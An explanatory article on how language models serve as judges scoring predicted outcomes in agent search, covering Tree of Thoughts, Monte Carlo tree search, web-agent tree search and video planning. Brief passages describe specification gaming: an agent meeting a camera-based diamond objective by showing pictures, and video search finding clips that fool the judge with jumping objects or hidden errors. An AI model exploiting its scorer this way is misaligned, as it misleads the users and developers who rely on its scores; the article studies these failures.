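# Language models as judges of predicted outcomes in agent search

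## What is being built when a language model scores predicted outcomes?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model operates something on a user's behalf, such as a web browser, a desktop computer or a robot arm. In the simplest agents, the model receives the user's instruction and the current screen, and outputs the next action. Other agents look ahead by generating several candidate actions, predicting what each would lead to, and having a language model rate every predicted result against a goal written in ordinary words. They then take the action with the best-rated result.

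Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, illustrate the procedure with a shopping agent that can click "Office Products", click "Electronics", or type "Disk" into a text box. Before the agent acts, a language model writes a short description of how each option would change the page, then predicts one further step. OpenAI's GPT-4o rates the three predicted sequences by how far they advance the user's instruction. "Electronics" scores highest, at 0.8, so the agent clicks it, looks at the page that loads, and repeats the process. The agent predicts outcomes before acting because shopping sites have many actions that can't be undone, such as submitting an order, and an agent that explores by clicking may perform one of them.

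### Four parts and one formula

Agents of this type have four parts. The *proposer* suggests candidate actions. The *predictor*, which papers usually call a world model, takes the current situation and one candidate action and returns a *predicted outcome*. This may be a paragraph of text, an image or a list of numbers. The *judge* is a language model that reads the outcome and the *goal text* (the written objective) and gives an answer that the system turns into a number, the *score*. The *search rule* determines what the agent does with the scores. In the simplest case, it picks the action with the highest score.

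Let s be the current state, A the set of candidates, f the predictor, g the goal text and J the judge. The agent's rule is then:

> Choose the action a in A that maximises J(g, f(s, a)).

The agent rarely has access to all of s, since a web page displays only part of the site's database, so in practice f and J use screenshots or page text. The candidate a can be a single action or a sequence. The *horizon*, H, is the number of steps the predictor predicts before the judge scores the outcome. With H = 2, as in the shopping example, f(s, a) describes two successive page changes. A web agent normally executes only the first action and then recomputes everything from the new state, which control engineers call model predictive control.

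The same rule covers systems that look quite different. In *DREAMSTEER* (2026), a predictor generates future camera images for a robot. An off-the-shelf vision-language model, given the instruction, estimates how much progress each image shows over the previous one, and the robot executes the highest-scoring sequence of movements. *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues at Meta, 2025) predicts futures in words and trains a critic to measure how far each is from the expected goal state. Its planner minimises this distance, which is equivalent to maximising a score equal to the negative of the distance.

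One model can fill several of these roles. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes language models acting as the policy (the proposer), the world model (the predictor) or the evaluator (the judge) in tree search, which explores branching sequences of steps. In the shopping example, GPT-4o fills all three roles using different prompts. The judge and the search rule can also be hard to separate. A prompt in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) gives a model the goal, the candidates, a forecast for each candidate, labeled as uncertain, and a numerical weight. The model then chooses an action directly, and may write a new one if every candidate looks inadequate. This design has no explicit J, so the formula fits it only loosely.

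Maximising J helps only if the candidates lead to different outcomes, the predictions show the difference, and the score reflects it. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) examined these conditions separately for robot models that generate actions together with video of their consequences. They found that selection could improve the outcome in relatively few decisions. In most others, the candidates' outcomes differed too little for even a perfect judge to help much.

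### What the judge reads

Researchers use the word "search" for at least three designs, which differ in what the judge has in front of it.

The outcome being scored may be real. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, built a web agent that actually visits the pages it is considering. A model that reads both images and text rates each page from 0 to 1, given the written instruction and the screenshots so far. The agent keeps unexplored branches in a queue, goes next to the most promising one, and backs out when another branch looks better. Each search tries up to five actions per page, goes five levels deep and scores at most twenty pages. The score is J(g, s′), where s′ is a state the agent has actually reached, so there is no prediction error. However, the agent must be able to go back. The experiments ran on self-hosted copies of websites, and as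 Gu and colleagues point out, backtracking there meant resetting the sandbox and replaying earlier actions, which is impossible on a live shopping site. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, got around this for research purposes by copying the whole virtual machine once per candidate action and executing each candidate in its own copy.

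A judge can also work from a *bare plan*, the candidate actions with no account of their consequences. The score is then J(g, s, a). Nguyen and colleagues also tested this arrangement. The proposer writes three candidates, and the judge ranks them using the instruction, the recent history and, where the agent has one, a tutorial for the task. Any forecasting happens inside the judge, where nobody can inspect it. Much of the older work on search with language models is closer to this design than to the shopping agent, because it searched over the model's own text on puzzles and mathematics problems.

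The subject here is the case in between, in which the judge scores a *predicted outcome*, J(g, f(s, a)). The agent has not acted, so there is nothing to undo, and the judge's input is more definite than a plan. But the prediction may be wrong. In the shopping system, the judge's prompt includes a warning that the predicted changes may not match the real website and that an unreasonable prediction probably means failure. The single score therefore combines how good the outcome would be if it happened with a penalty for outcomes that look unlikely to happen.

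Evidence about one design may not apply to another. A model that rates finished web pages accurately might be less accurate when rating a paragraph about a page that does not exist yet. A gain from "search" may also come entirely from real exploration or from ranking plans, rather than from predicting outcomes.

### Why the objective has to match the predictor's variables

A predictor isn't given the goal. In the shopping system, the prompt for predicting page changes contains the screenshot, the changes so far and the next operation, but not what the user wants. The model would predict the result of ordering the wrong disk just as it would for the right one. This is useful because one predictor can serve many tasks, but someone still has to supply a way to score the predicted outcomes against the goal. *Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same observation about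 predictors for robots, where the task enters only through the cost function that scores the outcomes.

The ability to score predicted outcomes has usually come from training. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes planners in which a reward predictor and a value function score imagined futures. Developers fit both to rewards recorded during experience. Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026) note in *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* that this limits the planner to tasks for which somebody has provided rewards.

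The alternative is to write the objective by hand, as a function that takes f(s, a) and returns a number. How hard this is depends on what f outputs. If f outputs a bank balance, "more is better" takes one line of code. If f outputs a screenshot and the goal is to find the cheapest red Toyota below $2,000, an example from Koh and colleagues, the code has to locate cars, colours and prices in an array of pixels. Prices are easier to find in web text, but the code still has to work out which price belongs to which car. If f outputs several hundred unlabelled numbers, the programmer does not know which of them concern cars. Dreamer, a widely used family of learned world models, has internal states of this last kind. *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language* (Barker and Leonetti, 2026) calls them "unintelligible".

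This difficulty predates language-model agents. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers agents whose utility function assigns a number to each state in the agent's own model of the world. To write such a function by hand, a programmer must understand those states, which is likely if the programmer designed the model and much less likely if the agent learned it. Replacing the model causes another problem. For example, a goal about temperature that is defined by the movement of atoms has no obvious meaning in a quantum model where atoms are not basic objects.

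De Blanc proposed a repair that searches for a map φ from states of the agent's new model to states of its old one, chosen to make the two models' predictions agree as closely as possible. The agent then evaluates a new state x by U(φ(x)), where U is the old utility function. In his example, an agent has modelled a corridor as four squares, with utility 1 for standing at the right-hand end and 0 elsewhere, and then learns that there are five. His program matched the new right-hand end to the old one with near certainty and split the new middle square about evenly between the two old middle squares, so the agent still heads for the right-hand end. He described the method as ad hoc, and as computationally intractable for large models.

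*Ontology identification problem*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, distinguishes defining a goal clearly from finding what the goal refers to inside an agent's model. Its example is an agent meant to make diamonds. Diamond can be defined precisely as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms, but a programmer who knows this definition may still not know how to find diamonds in the agent's model. If the model is a black-box predictor, only its output has a known meaning, such as the images it expects from a camera. An objective defined on those images would reward pictures of diamonds, so an agent could satisfy it by holding such pictures up to the camera.

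A common workaround in robotics is to give the goal in the predictor's own format. The user supplies a photograph of the desired end state, the system encodes it the same way it encodes everything else, and the planner picks the action whose predicted state is closest to the encoded photograph. This works but is awkward. Li and colleagues point out that somebody must take the photograph in the target scene before the robot acts, and that one such system, V-JEPA 2-AC, needs two intermediate images as well as the final one for a single pick-and-place task.

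### What a judge seems to remove

A judge that reads ordinary language appears to remove the need to define the goal in terms of the predictor's outputs. If the predictor f outputs text or images, a language model can read the outcome and the goal text together, so nobody has to specify which pixels make up a car. The judge takes the place of de Blanc's map φ by translating the predicted outcome back into the terms in which the user stated the goal. A developer can then swap the predictor without rewriting the objective, as long as the judge can read the new outputs.

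When a model's internal states are not readable, the developer can add a translator. Barker and Leonetti trained one to turn Dreamer's internal states into sentences, then rewarded the agent for reaching states whose translation matched a requested goal. These agents performed about as well as agents with direct access to each goal's true reward. However, the translator learned from descriptions produced by hand-written rules with access to the simulator's real state, so some of the work of matching words to variables had moved into training.

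How well the match holds depends on the model that does the matching. Call V the *true value*, meaning how well the real outcome s′ meets the goal the user had in mind. The gap between score and true value then splits in two:

> J(g, f(s, a)) − V(s′) = [J(g, f(s, a)) − J(g, s′)] + [J(g, s′) − V(s′)]

The first bracket is the error from the predictor, which would be zero if f had returned the real outcome. The second bracket is the *judge error*, which remains even when the prediction is perfect.

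Li and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to isolating the second bracket. A simulated robot had to choose among twelve candidate motions in 288 tasks with unfamiliar pictures and wording. Their scorer is simpler than a judge that writes out an answer. It places videos and sentences in a common space and measures how closely they align. The robot completed 87% of the tasks with predicted futures and 93% with the true futures, so relying on predictions lowered the success rate by only six points. When they kept the true futures but changed the scorer, the success rate fell to 33% with a smaller model from the same family and to 0% with an older type of video encoder. The goal texts and outcomes were the same for all three scorers, so whether the words worked as an objective depended on the scorer.

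Barbeau and colleagues report a result that supports the same conclusion. Their planner converts an instruction into target states inside the predictor's own space, and it outperformed planners that used vision-language models as rewards. One of those planners used the environment's true dynamics, so even perfect prediction did not make up for a noisy score. The comparison is uneven because their system learned from demonstrations in the same environments, whereas the appeal of a general-purpose judge is that it should need none.

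It is still unclear whether goals stated in words become usable objectives, and for which goals. If they do, a builder could attach almost any describable aim to a capable predictor. This would be a practical version of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. A second open question is whether the dispositions of the judge, J, might steer the agent in place of the goal the user wrote. J is a trained model with its own dispositions about what looks finished, what sounds plausible and perhaps what is acceptable. The search maximises J's score, which depends on these dispositions as well as on the goal text.

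## How do the judge's words become a choice of action?

A search rule compares numbers, but a language model returns text, so most systems of this kind convert the judge's answer into a score and then use the scores to choose an action. Researchers developed the main methods for both steps in 2023 and 2024, on puzzles, mathematics problems and simulated websites. Only one of the four systems described here scores predicted outcomes. The others score reasoning steps or situations the agent has actually reached, but developers can use the same methods to score predictions.

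### Labels, votes and the Game of 24

A language model normally writes its answer from left to right without going back, so an early mistake can spoil the rest. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write several alternatives for each reasoning step, evaluate them, and continue only from the best. Their main test was the Game of 24, in which the player must make 24 from four numbers, using basic arithmetic and each number once. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). Each step is a single equation. For example, "13 − 9 = 4" leaves 4, 4 and 10.

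The judge receives the remaining numbers and a *value prompt*, an instruction to evaluate them in a fixed format. Here the judge must answer "sure" if the numbers can reach 24, "impossible" if they can't, and "likely" or "maybe" in between. Before answering, the model tries a few sums (5, 5 and 14 add up to 24) and applies rules of thumb (1, 2 and 3 are too small). Yao and colleagues collected three answers for every candidate.

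The labels then have to be converted to numbers. Yao and colleagues describe this conversion only as heuristic and argue that the evaluations need to be only approximately right. But the choice of numbers can change which candidate ranks first. Suppose candidate P is labeled "sure" once and "impossible" twice, while candidate Q is labeled "maybe" three times. If "sure" counts as 10, "maybe" as 1 and "impossible" as 0, P wins 10 to 3. If "sure" counts as only 2, Q wins 3 to 2.

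The search rule in this game is breadth-first search. At each of the three steps, the program extends every surviving partial solution, scores all the results, and keeps the five best. On 100 relatively hard games, GPT-4 solved 7.3% when it answered directly and 4.0% when it wrote out its reasoning first (chain-of-thought prompting). With the search it solved 74%, or 45% if the program kept only one candidate per step. Even with 100 chain-of-thought attempts per game, at least one was right in only 49% of games. The search that kept five candidates cost $0.74 per game, and the 100 attempts cost $0.47. Much of the search's advantage came from catching early errors, since about 60% of chain-of-thought attempts had already failed after the first equation.

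Yao and colleagues also swapped the models in the two roles, which gives a rough idea of how much each role mattered:

| | GPT-4 as judge | GPT-3.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as proposer | 74% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 as proposer | 31% | 19% |

Using a weaker judge lowered performance by 10 to 12 points, while using a weaker proposer lowered it by more than 40. These results may not hold for other tasks, because the judge in this game can check its answer with a little arithmetic.

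Crosswords were harder to judge. There the program used depth-first search, which follows the most promising branch and backs out when the judge labels any remaining clue "impossible". GPT-4 sometimes gave that label to clues with rare answers, such as the obsolete word "agend", which it treated as a misspelling of "agenda". Pruning on these labels still improved results on average, even though it ruled out some correct solutions. With pruning, the program solved 4 of 20 puzzles and got 60% of words right. When Yao and colleagues switched pruning off, it got 41.5% of words right. The unpruned search reached the correct solution in 4 puzzles, including 3 that the pruned search could not solve within its limit of 100 steps, but it returned only one of those four solutions as its final answer.

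For creative writing, where no label marks a passage as coherent, the judge voted instead. GPT-4 wrote five plans for a passage, compared them, and held five votes on which was most promising. It then wrote five passages from the winning plan and chose among them in the same way. In a blind comparison with chain-of-thought passages, some of the paper's authors preferred the passage found by search in 41 cases and the chain-of-thought passage in 21, and found the two similar in 38. GPT-4's ratings also favoured the passages found by search, but GPT-4 had selected those passages itself.

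### A predictor and a tree

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) added predicted outcomes. Its system, Reasoning via Planning, uses the same language model to predict states and evaluate steps. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, the model takes a description of the stacks and an action such as "pick up the orange block", then generates a description of what changes. The system plans using only these descriptions.

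The score for a step, which Hao and colleagues call a reward, can draw on four quantities:

- the log-probability that the model assigns to the action in the current situation;
- the model's agreement with itself about the next state, measured as the share of repeated predictions that match the most common one;
- self-evaluation, in which the program asks the model whether the step is correct and reads off the probability of "Yes" as the next word;
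- a hand-written rule for the task, which in Blocksworld counts how many of the goal's conditions the predicted state meets.

Only self-evaluation counts as a judge's score here. The log-probability measures how likely the model was to propose the action anyway, and agreement is a check on the predictor. Using the probability of "Yes" is more practical than using labels because it is a continuous number, so nobody has to assign a value to "maybe". However, it requires access to the model's probabilities.

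Breadth-first search spends about the same effort on every surviving branch. Hao and colleagues instead used Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from Go programs, which decides during the search where to look next. It repeats four phases. In *selection*, the program moves down the tree, choosing an action at each level, until it reaches a leaf. In *expansion*, it gets several candidate actions for the leaf's state and predicts the result of each. In *simulation*, it repeatedly takes the candidate with the highest immediate reward until the plan ends. In *backpropagation*, it uses the rewards along the path to update each action's Q(s, a), the estimated future reward of taking action a in state s.

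The selection phase uses this rule:

> Choose the action a that maximises Q(s, a) + w √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

N(s) is the number of times the search has visited state s, N(s, a) is the number of visits to the state that a leads to, and w is a constant. The first term favours actions that have scored well. The second term is large for actions the search has rarely tried and shrinks as the search tries them more. Suppose w = 1 and the search has visited a state ten times, trying action X eight times with Q = 0.6 and action Y twice with Q = 0.4. The rule scores X at about 1.14 and Y at about 1.47, so the search tries Y. If Y's estimate stays at 0.4, the search tries Y three times in a row and then returns to X.

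Since the rule adds the two terms, the scale of the scores matters as well as their order. If a developer multiplies every score by ten and leaves w unchanged, X gets about 6.5 and Y about 5.1, so the search stays with X. The search explores less, even though the scores still rank the two actions in the same order.

When its rounds run out, the program must pick a plan. It can follow the highest Q from the start, take the path it visited most, or take the path with the highest reward in any round. Hao and colleagues often got the best results from the highest-reward path, although that choice is the most exposed to a reward that is too high by accident.

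With chain-of-thought prompting, Meta's LLaMA-33B solved 17% of Blocksworld problems that need two steps, 2% of those that need four and none of those that need six. With 20 rounds of search, it solved 100%, 88% and 42%. GPT-4, a much stronger model, solved 40% of the six-step problems with chain-of-thought prompting, about the same as LLaMA-33B with search.

A judge contributed little to these results, however, because the main Blocksworld runs combined the action's log-probability with the hand-written count of goal conditions. That combination solved 88% of problems in a separate comparison of rewards, and adding self-evaluation raised the figure to 91%. Self-evaluation alone solved 14%, compared with 2% for no reward. A programmer can write the counting rule because Blocksworld states are short lists in a known vocabulary ("the blue block is on the table"), which is rarely true of a web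 page.

On 300 school mathematics problems, Hao and colleagues compared agreement alone with agreement plus self-evaluation. Self-evaluation raised accuracy from 35% to 41% with one round of search, but with ten rounds the difference was a single problem. The gain was larger on logic puzzles, where self-evaluation was the only reward. The share of fully correct proofs rose from 64.8% with chain-of-thought prompting to 78.8% with search, though Hao and colleagues did not measure how much of this gain came from the judge.

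### Adding agreement to the judge's score

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, kept Monte Carlo tree search but replaced predictions with real observations. The agent searches Wikipedia or clicks on a product, and the judge scores the situation after reading what came back. The score is a weighted sum:

> V(s) = λ · LM(s) + (1 − λ) · SC(s)

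LM(s) comes from a rating between 1 and 10 that the model writes after explaining its reasoning. SC(s), the self-consistency score, is higher when the proposer generates the same action several times in the same situation, on the theory that actions generated more often are more likely to be right. Zhou and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for question answering and the Game of 24, and to 0.8 for programming and shopping.

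The weight λ can decide which action wins. Suppose the judge rates action X at 0.6 and action Y at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the proposer suggested X in 80% of its samples and Y in 20%. With λ = 0.5, X wins by 0.70 to 0.55. With λ = 0.8, Y wins by 0.76 to 0.64. This formula gives an action points for being suggested often, regardless of what the user asked for.

The evidence for the self-consistency term is weak. Success on the Game of 24 was 44% with it and 40% without it, a difference of two games out of 50. The evidence for the judge is stronger. On 100 questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, the full system answered 63% correctly, compared with 37% without the judge. However, the test environment reported whether each finished answer was right, and the agent had up to 50 attempts, so the judge only had to guide the agent towards an answer that the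 environment would then check.

Real feedback also corrects the judge during the search. After each attempt, the program updates the value of every state along the path:

> new V(s) = [ old V(s) × (N(s) − 1) + r ] / N(s)

Here r is the result of the attempt. If the judge's rating counts as one observation, the value of a state rated 0.8 falls to 0.4 after one failed attempt and to about 0.27 after two. An agent that searches only over predictions can't correct itself this way, because r would have to come from the judge or another model.

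Much of a rating's meaning depends on the developer who writes the prompt. For question answering, Zhou and colleagues' value prompt allows an unfinished attempt to count as correct if its steps so far are correct. Its worked example gives 10 out of 10 to a sensible first search, so a top score means that nothing has gone wrong yet. In the shopping prompt, an example attempt gets 5 out of 10 for buying a $100 box of snacks for a user whose limit was $30. The user's instruction does not specify how serious it is to exceed the limit, so the developer sets this through the examples, and a different developer might have given the same attempt 1.

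### Scores for real web pages

Koh and colleagues, whose web agent visits pages before committing to a path, use a simpler scale. They prompt the judge to say whether the agent has completed the task and, if not, whether it is on course to do so. Completion counts as 1, being on course as 0.5, and anything else as 0. The judge, GPT-4o, answers 20 times, writing out its reasoning each time, and the score is the average.

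The agent uses these scores to order its queue of unexplored pages, a method called best-first search. A new page enters the queue with the score of the page that led to it, because scoring it immediately would mean resetting the simulated site more often. The search stops when a page's score passes a fixed threshold or the agent reaches its page limit, and the agent returns to the best page it found. On VisualWebArena, a set of 910 tasks that often require looking at images, search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4%. On the 812 mostly text-based tasks of WebArena, the rate rose from 15.0% to 19.2%. Other methods were also improving agents at the time. Koh and colleagues' comparison includes AgentOccam, which uses a redesigned input format and no tree search, at 43.1% on WebArena.

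On 200 of the VisualWebArena tasks, they changed the scorer and kept the rest of the agent the same:

| Scorer | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None (no search) | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one answer | 28.5% |
| LLaVA, 20 answers | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o, 5 answers | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20 answers | 37.0% |
| The benchmark's own success check | 43.5% |

LLaVA, a smaller open model that could see only the current screenshot, beat a single GPT-4o answer by three tasks, too few to mean much. GPT-4o with 20 answers achieved about two thirds of the gain possible with the benchmark's own check.

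That check returns 1 for a completed task and 0 for everything else, so it can't help the search choose between unfinished pages. It still beat a judge that rates partial progress, which suggests that much of a score's value on these tasks comes from recognising success and stopping there. The agent might complete more than 43.5% of tasks with a judge that recognised success perfectly and also rated progress well. The other 56.5% of tasks failed even with perfect recognition, so the agent never reached a successful page on them within its limits.

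Koh and colleagues also used the same GPT-4o judge for best-of-n, generating several complete attempts and keeping the one with the highest score. Success levelled off at about 30% after seven attempts, while tree search reached 32% with a limit of five pages and 37% with twenty. Since the judge was the same, the gap comes from where each method applied its scores. Tree search can use them to abandon a bad path halfway, whereas best-of-n scores only finished attempts.

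### What "on track" is worth

The value of 0.5 for an unfinished but promising page is a developer's choice, and it can determine the action. Take an invented case in which an agent compares three actions, with ten answers from the judge for each. The last three columns give the average score when "on track" counts 0.5, 0.7 or 0.2:

| Action | Complete | On track | Wrong | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
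| A | 2 | 6 | 2 | **0.50** | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| B | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0.45 | **0.63** | 0.18 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.47 | **0.42** |

Each action wins in one column, although the goal text, the outcomes and the judge's answers are the same in every column. If v is the value of "on track", the scores are 0.2 + 0.6v for A, 0.9v for B and 0.4 + 0.1v for C. C, a gamble on finishing at once, wins when v is below 0.4. A wins when v is between 0.4 and about 0.67, and B, which favours steady progress, wins when v is higher than that.

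If the score is meant to estimate the chance of eventual success, v should equal the share of on-track situations from which the agent goes on to succeed. That share depends on how much of the task is left and how good the proposer is, so no single constant can be right for both the first and last steps of a ten-step task. A developer could estimate v separately for early and late steps from records of past attempts.

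Scoring "wrong" as 0 is also a design choice. It gives opening an irrelevant page the same score as ordering the wrong item, although only the order harms the user. This makes no difference on a copy of a website that resets after each attempt, but it would on a live site, where C, the action with the most "wrong" answers, could be the most dangerous.

### Ratings, comparisons and votes

A judge that rates each outcome separately gives an *absolute rating*. A developer can instead show the judge two outcomes and ask which is better (*pairwise comparison*), or show it all the outcomes and ask for the best one (a *vote*). Comparisons and votes don't require the developer to assign a value to "on track", because they use only the order of the outcomes.

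To rescore the invented case this way, we draw one of the ten answers for A and one for B at random, and the better label wins. A wins 26% of such draws, B wins 18%, and the rest are ties. A also beats C by 42% to 34%, and B beats C by 45% to 41%. The resulting order is A, B, C, and finding it doesn't require choosing a value for v. A real pairwise judge would read the two outcomes together, so it might detect differences that separate labels don't show.

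Comparing candidates in pairs also has drawbacks. Five candidates make 10 pairs and 20 make 190, so the number of calls to the judge grows quickly. The results can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, in which case the system needs another rule to pick a winner. A comparison also doesn't measure how much better the winner is, or whether the winner is a good choice.

Votes share this last problem. In Tree of Thoughts, each vote gives 1 to the chosen candidate and 0 to the others, so some candidate wins even if all five are bad. That is acceptable when the program must write one of five passages. Koh and colleagues' agent could not use votes to decide when to stop, because it needs a score it can compare with a fixed threshold and with the scores of pages it saw much earlier in the search. This is one reason tree search usually relies on absolute ratings, even though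 the numbers are arbitrary.

### What averaging removes

A language model that samples its answers at random may label the same page "complete" once and "on track" the next time. Averaging several answers reduces this variation. If single answers have standard deviation σ, the average of n independent answers has standard deviation σ/√n, so averaging four times as many answers halves it. Koh and colleagues' success rates of 28.5%, 32.5% and 37.0% with 1, 5 and 20 answers fit this pattern, although they come from only 200 tasks.

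Averaging may help the search by breaking ties between pages, as well as by reducing noise. One answer on Koh and colleagues' scale can produce only three scores, so many pages tie, while the average of 20 answers can take 41 values. A judge that returned a continuous number, such as the probability of "Yes" in Reasoning via Planning, might get some of the same benefit from a single answer.

Ten or twenty answers can be too few when candidates are close. In the invented case, A leads B by 0.05 when "on track" counts as 0.5, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.11. Another ten answers per action could easily reverse the order. Reducing the standard error to half the lead would take about 200 answers per action.

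Averaging reduces the random part of the judge error defined earlier, but not the systematic part, which recurs in every answer. If the judge's typical answer for a page is 0.8 and the page is worth 0.3, averaging more answers brings the result closer to 0.8. GPT-4's treatment of "agend" as a typing error is probably systematic, because the model does not seem to have learned the word, and asking again would not change that. A misleading example in the value prompt also causes systematic error, because it affects every answer.

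### Practice in 2026

The systems of 2023 and 2024 mostly used a general-purpose model as the judge, with no extra training. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) surveys the methods that have followed, with a focus on Monte Carlo tree search. Many developers now train a separate model for scoring. A *process reward model* scores intermediate steps, and an *outcome reward model* scores only finished answers. Other systems still let the proposing model evaluate its own work, which avoids the need to collect data and maintain a second model. LLaMA-Berry, a system for mathematics, uses a trained pairwise judge and combines its local preferences with an overall win–loss score to produce something like an absolute rating.

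Other systems also use weighted sums like Zhou and colleagues'. AlphaLLM, another system in the survey, sums an estimate of future value, a step score and an outcome score, each with its own weight. Wei and colleagues describe such mixtures as more complex but more robust than a single score. Like λ and the value of "on track", each weight affects the agent's choice but does not appear in the user's goal.

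Systems also differ in how they combine scores along a path. Wei and colleagues list averages or sums as typical for mathematics, the maximum for code, and the minimum for tasks that combine retrieved documents, where one bad step ruins the answer. Suppose one path has step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another has 0.6 at every step. The uneven path scores higher by the average (0.63 against 0.60) and the maximum, but lower by the minimum. Sharon, of Texas A&M University, describes Tree of Thoughts methods in the terms of classical search and finds the literature fragmented, with ad hoc implementations and inconsistent terms, so "value" may mean different things in different papers.

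For agents that act in an environment, Wei and colleagues recommend a composite score, 20 to 50 rounds of search, and a depth that matches the length of the task. Their reference methods for these agents are still Reasoning via Planning and Language Agent Tree Search, both from 2023. The newer systems they list are for mathematics and code, where a program can check the final answer or run tests. They report that search in those fields routinely brings gains of 10 to 40% over the model's first answer, and they consider it most effective where such a check, or a very accurate judge, is available. A goal written in ordinary words often has no such check, so the agent depends more on the judge.

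## Which goals can be given to an agent in words?

A user can type any sentence as the goal text, but it influences the agent only through the judge's scores. If the judge gives every predicted outcome the same score, the text has no effect on the agent's choice, even if it is clear to a human reader. Whether a goal can be given in words therefore depends on the predictor and the judge as well as the wording.

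### A definition of expressibility

Call a goal *expressible* for a given predictor, judge and set of candidates if some goal text makes the judge rank the predicted outcomes as the goal itself would rank the real ones. Write s′(a) for the real outcome of candidate a. The goal is expressible if there is a text g such that, for any two candidates a and b,

> J(g, f(s, a)) > J(g, f(s, b)) exactly when V(s′(a)) > V(s′(b)).

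Real systems meet this condition only approximately. A weaker condition is enough for an agent that simply takes the best-rated action, since only the top of the ranking has to be right.

For a goal to count as expressible, the user has to write g before the agent proposes anything, and the same g has to work in every situation the goal covers. Otherwise, a user who had already compared the products could write "prefer the page for item 4417", and almost any goal would qualify.

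A goal can stop being expressible when the candidates change. Suppose a judge can't tell 300 diamonds from 310. It will correctly rank three plans that yield 3, 30 and 300 diamonds. If the proposer adds a plan that yields 310, the judge can't rank the top two, even though the goal's text and the judge are the same.

Ranking outcomes also differs from stating a goal and from recognising when it has been met. People can sometimes recognise a goal they can't state. Some would know at once whether a room felt like their grandmother's kitchen, for example, but could not write down what makes it so. Koh and colleagues' success check can identify completed tasks but can't rank unfinished ones. The votes in Tree of Thoughts select the best passage without establishing whether it is good.

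### Three goals to test it on

Suppose an agent with the goal "buy the cheapest red blanket" is on a results page that lists a red blanket for $18, another for $22 and a burgundy one for $15. It has three candidate actions, one for ordering each blanket. The predictor can copy the name, colour and price from the current page into its description of the order page, which gives the judge nearly everything it needs. The goal doesn't specify whether burgundy counts as red, but the user could settle that in a few more words.

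"Cheapest" describes a relation between blankets. A judge given only the predicted order page for the $22 blanket may give it the same top rating as the $18 one, because both pages show a completed purchase of a red blanket. The judge also needs the other prices, either from the current page or by comparing the predicted orders side by side. The goal can then be expressed for these candidates, but not if the cheapest red blanket is on an unopened page of results, because the predictor has to invent its price.

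"Leave the customer satisfied" is harder, because the prediction may not mention satisfaction. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) includes a typical prompt, in which the predictor must describe the next observation in one paragraph, in the style of the environment's text output. For an agent that answers support tickets, the prediction might be "Ticket closed. Refund issued." The judge can guess from general knowledge that customers like refunds, but it would guess the same for a customer who wanted a replacement.

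If two actions lead to the same predicted text, then f(s, a) = f(s, b), and J gives both the same score for every possible g. (Random variation between the judge's answers may separate them, but not in a way that tracks the goal.) Rewording the goal can't fix this, so either the predictor has to change or the judge needs extra information. The prompt in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* gives the predictor the task goal, which the shopping agent's prompt did not. The predictor could then mention what the user cares about, provided it has some basis for predicting it.

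With the third goal, "make as many diamonds as possible", the judge can fail to tell a better plan from a worse one even when the predictions are perfect. Suppose it uses Koh and colleagues' three-level scale. If it treats the goal as met once there are some diamonds, a plan that makes one diamond and a plan that makes a million both score 1. If it treats the goal as unmet because more diamonds are always possible, both plans score 0.5 for being on course. The plans tie in either case, and averaging twenty answers doesn't separate them if all twenty are the same.

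Other scoring methods can rank these two plans. A pairwise judge would presumably prefer a million diamonds to one. A developer could also ask the judge for the number of diamonds and use that as the score, but if the prediction states the number, a short program could extract it, and the language model contributes little.

### Predictors that answer questions

Some systems widen the range of usable goals by changing what the predictor returns or how the judge scores it. *Video Language Planning* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, a robot planner built at Google DeepMind, MIT and Berkeley. Given an instruction such as "make a line", a vision-language model proposes short actions in words, and a video model generates several clips of each action. The judge, a second vision-language model, estimates from the last image of each clip how many steps remain before the robot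 reaches the goal. The score is the negative of this estimate, so fewer remaining steps means a higher score.

The program keeps several video plans going at once and extends each with its best-scoring clip. Every five steps it replaces the worst plan with a copy of the best. Du and colleagues generated 50 plans for each task and method, and checked by eye how many showed the task completed:

| Task | Simulation, no judge | Simulation, judge | Real scenes, no judge | Real scenes, judge |
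|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move blocks to an area | 10% | 58% | 20% | 78% |
| Group blocks by colour | 42% | 98% | 64% | 100% |
| Make a line | 8% | 66% | 4% | 56% |

These figures measure whether the imagined video reached the goal, not whether a robot did. The search works by maximising the judge's scores, so removing the judge also removed the search, and the gains can only be attributed to the two together.

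Counting the remaining steps solves one of the problems with the diamond goal, because it distinguishes many degrees of progress. But it only works for goals with a defined end. Du and colleagues trained the judge on recordings of tasks that ended in success, and no such recordings exist for "as many as possible", because the agent could always collect another diamond.

Video can also mislead the judge. The search sometimes found clips in which a key object jumped to the desired place or the final image hid the part of the scene that was still wrong. Du and colleagues therefore discarded any clip that raised the score by more than a fixed amount. This rule presumably also removes some clips that show real but unusually fast progress.

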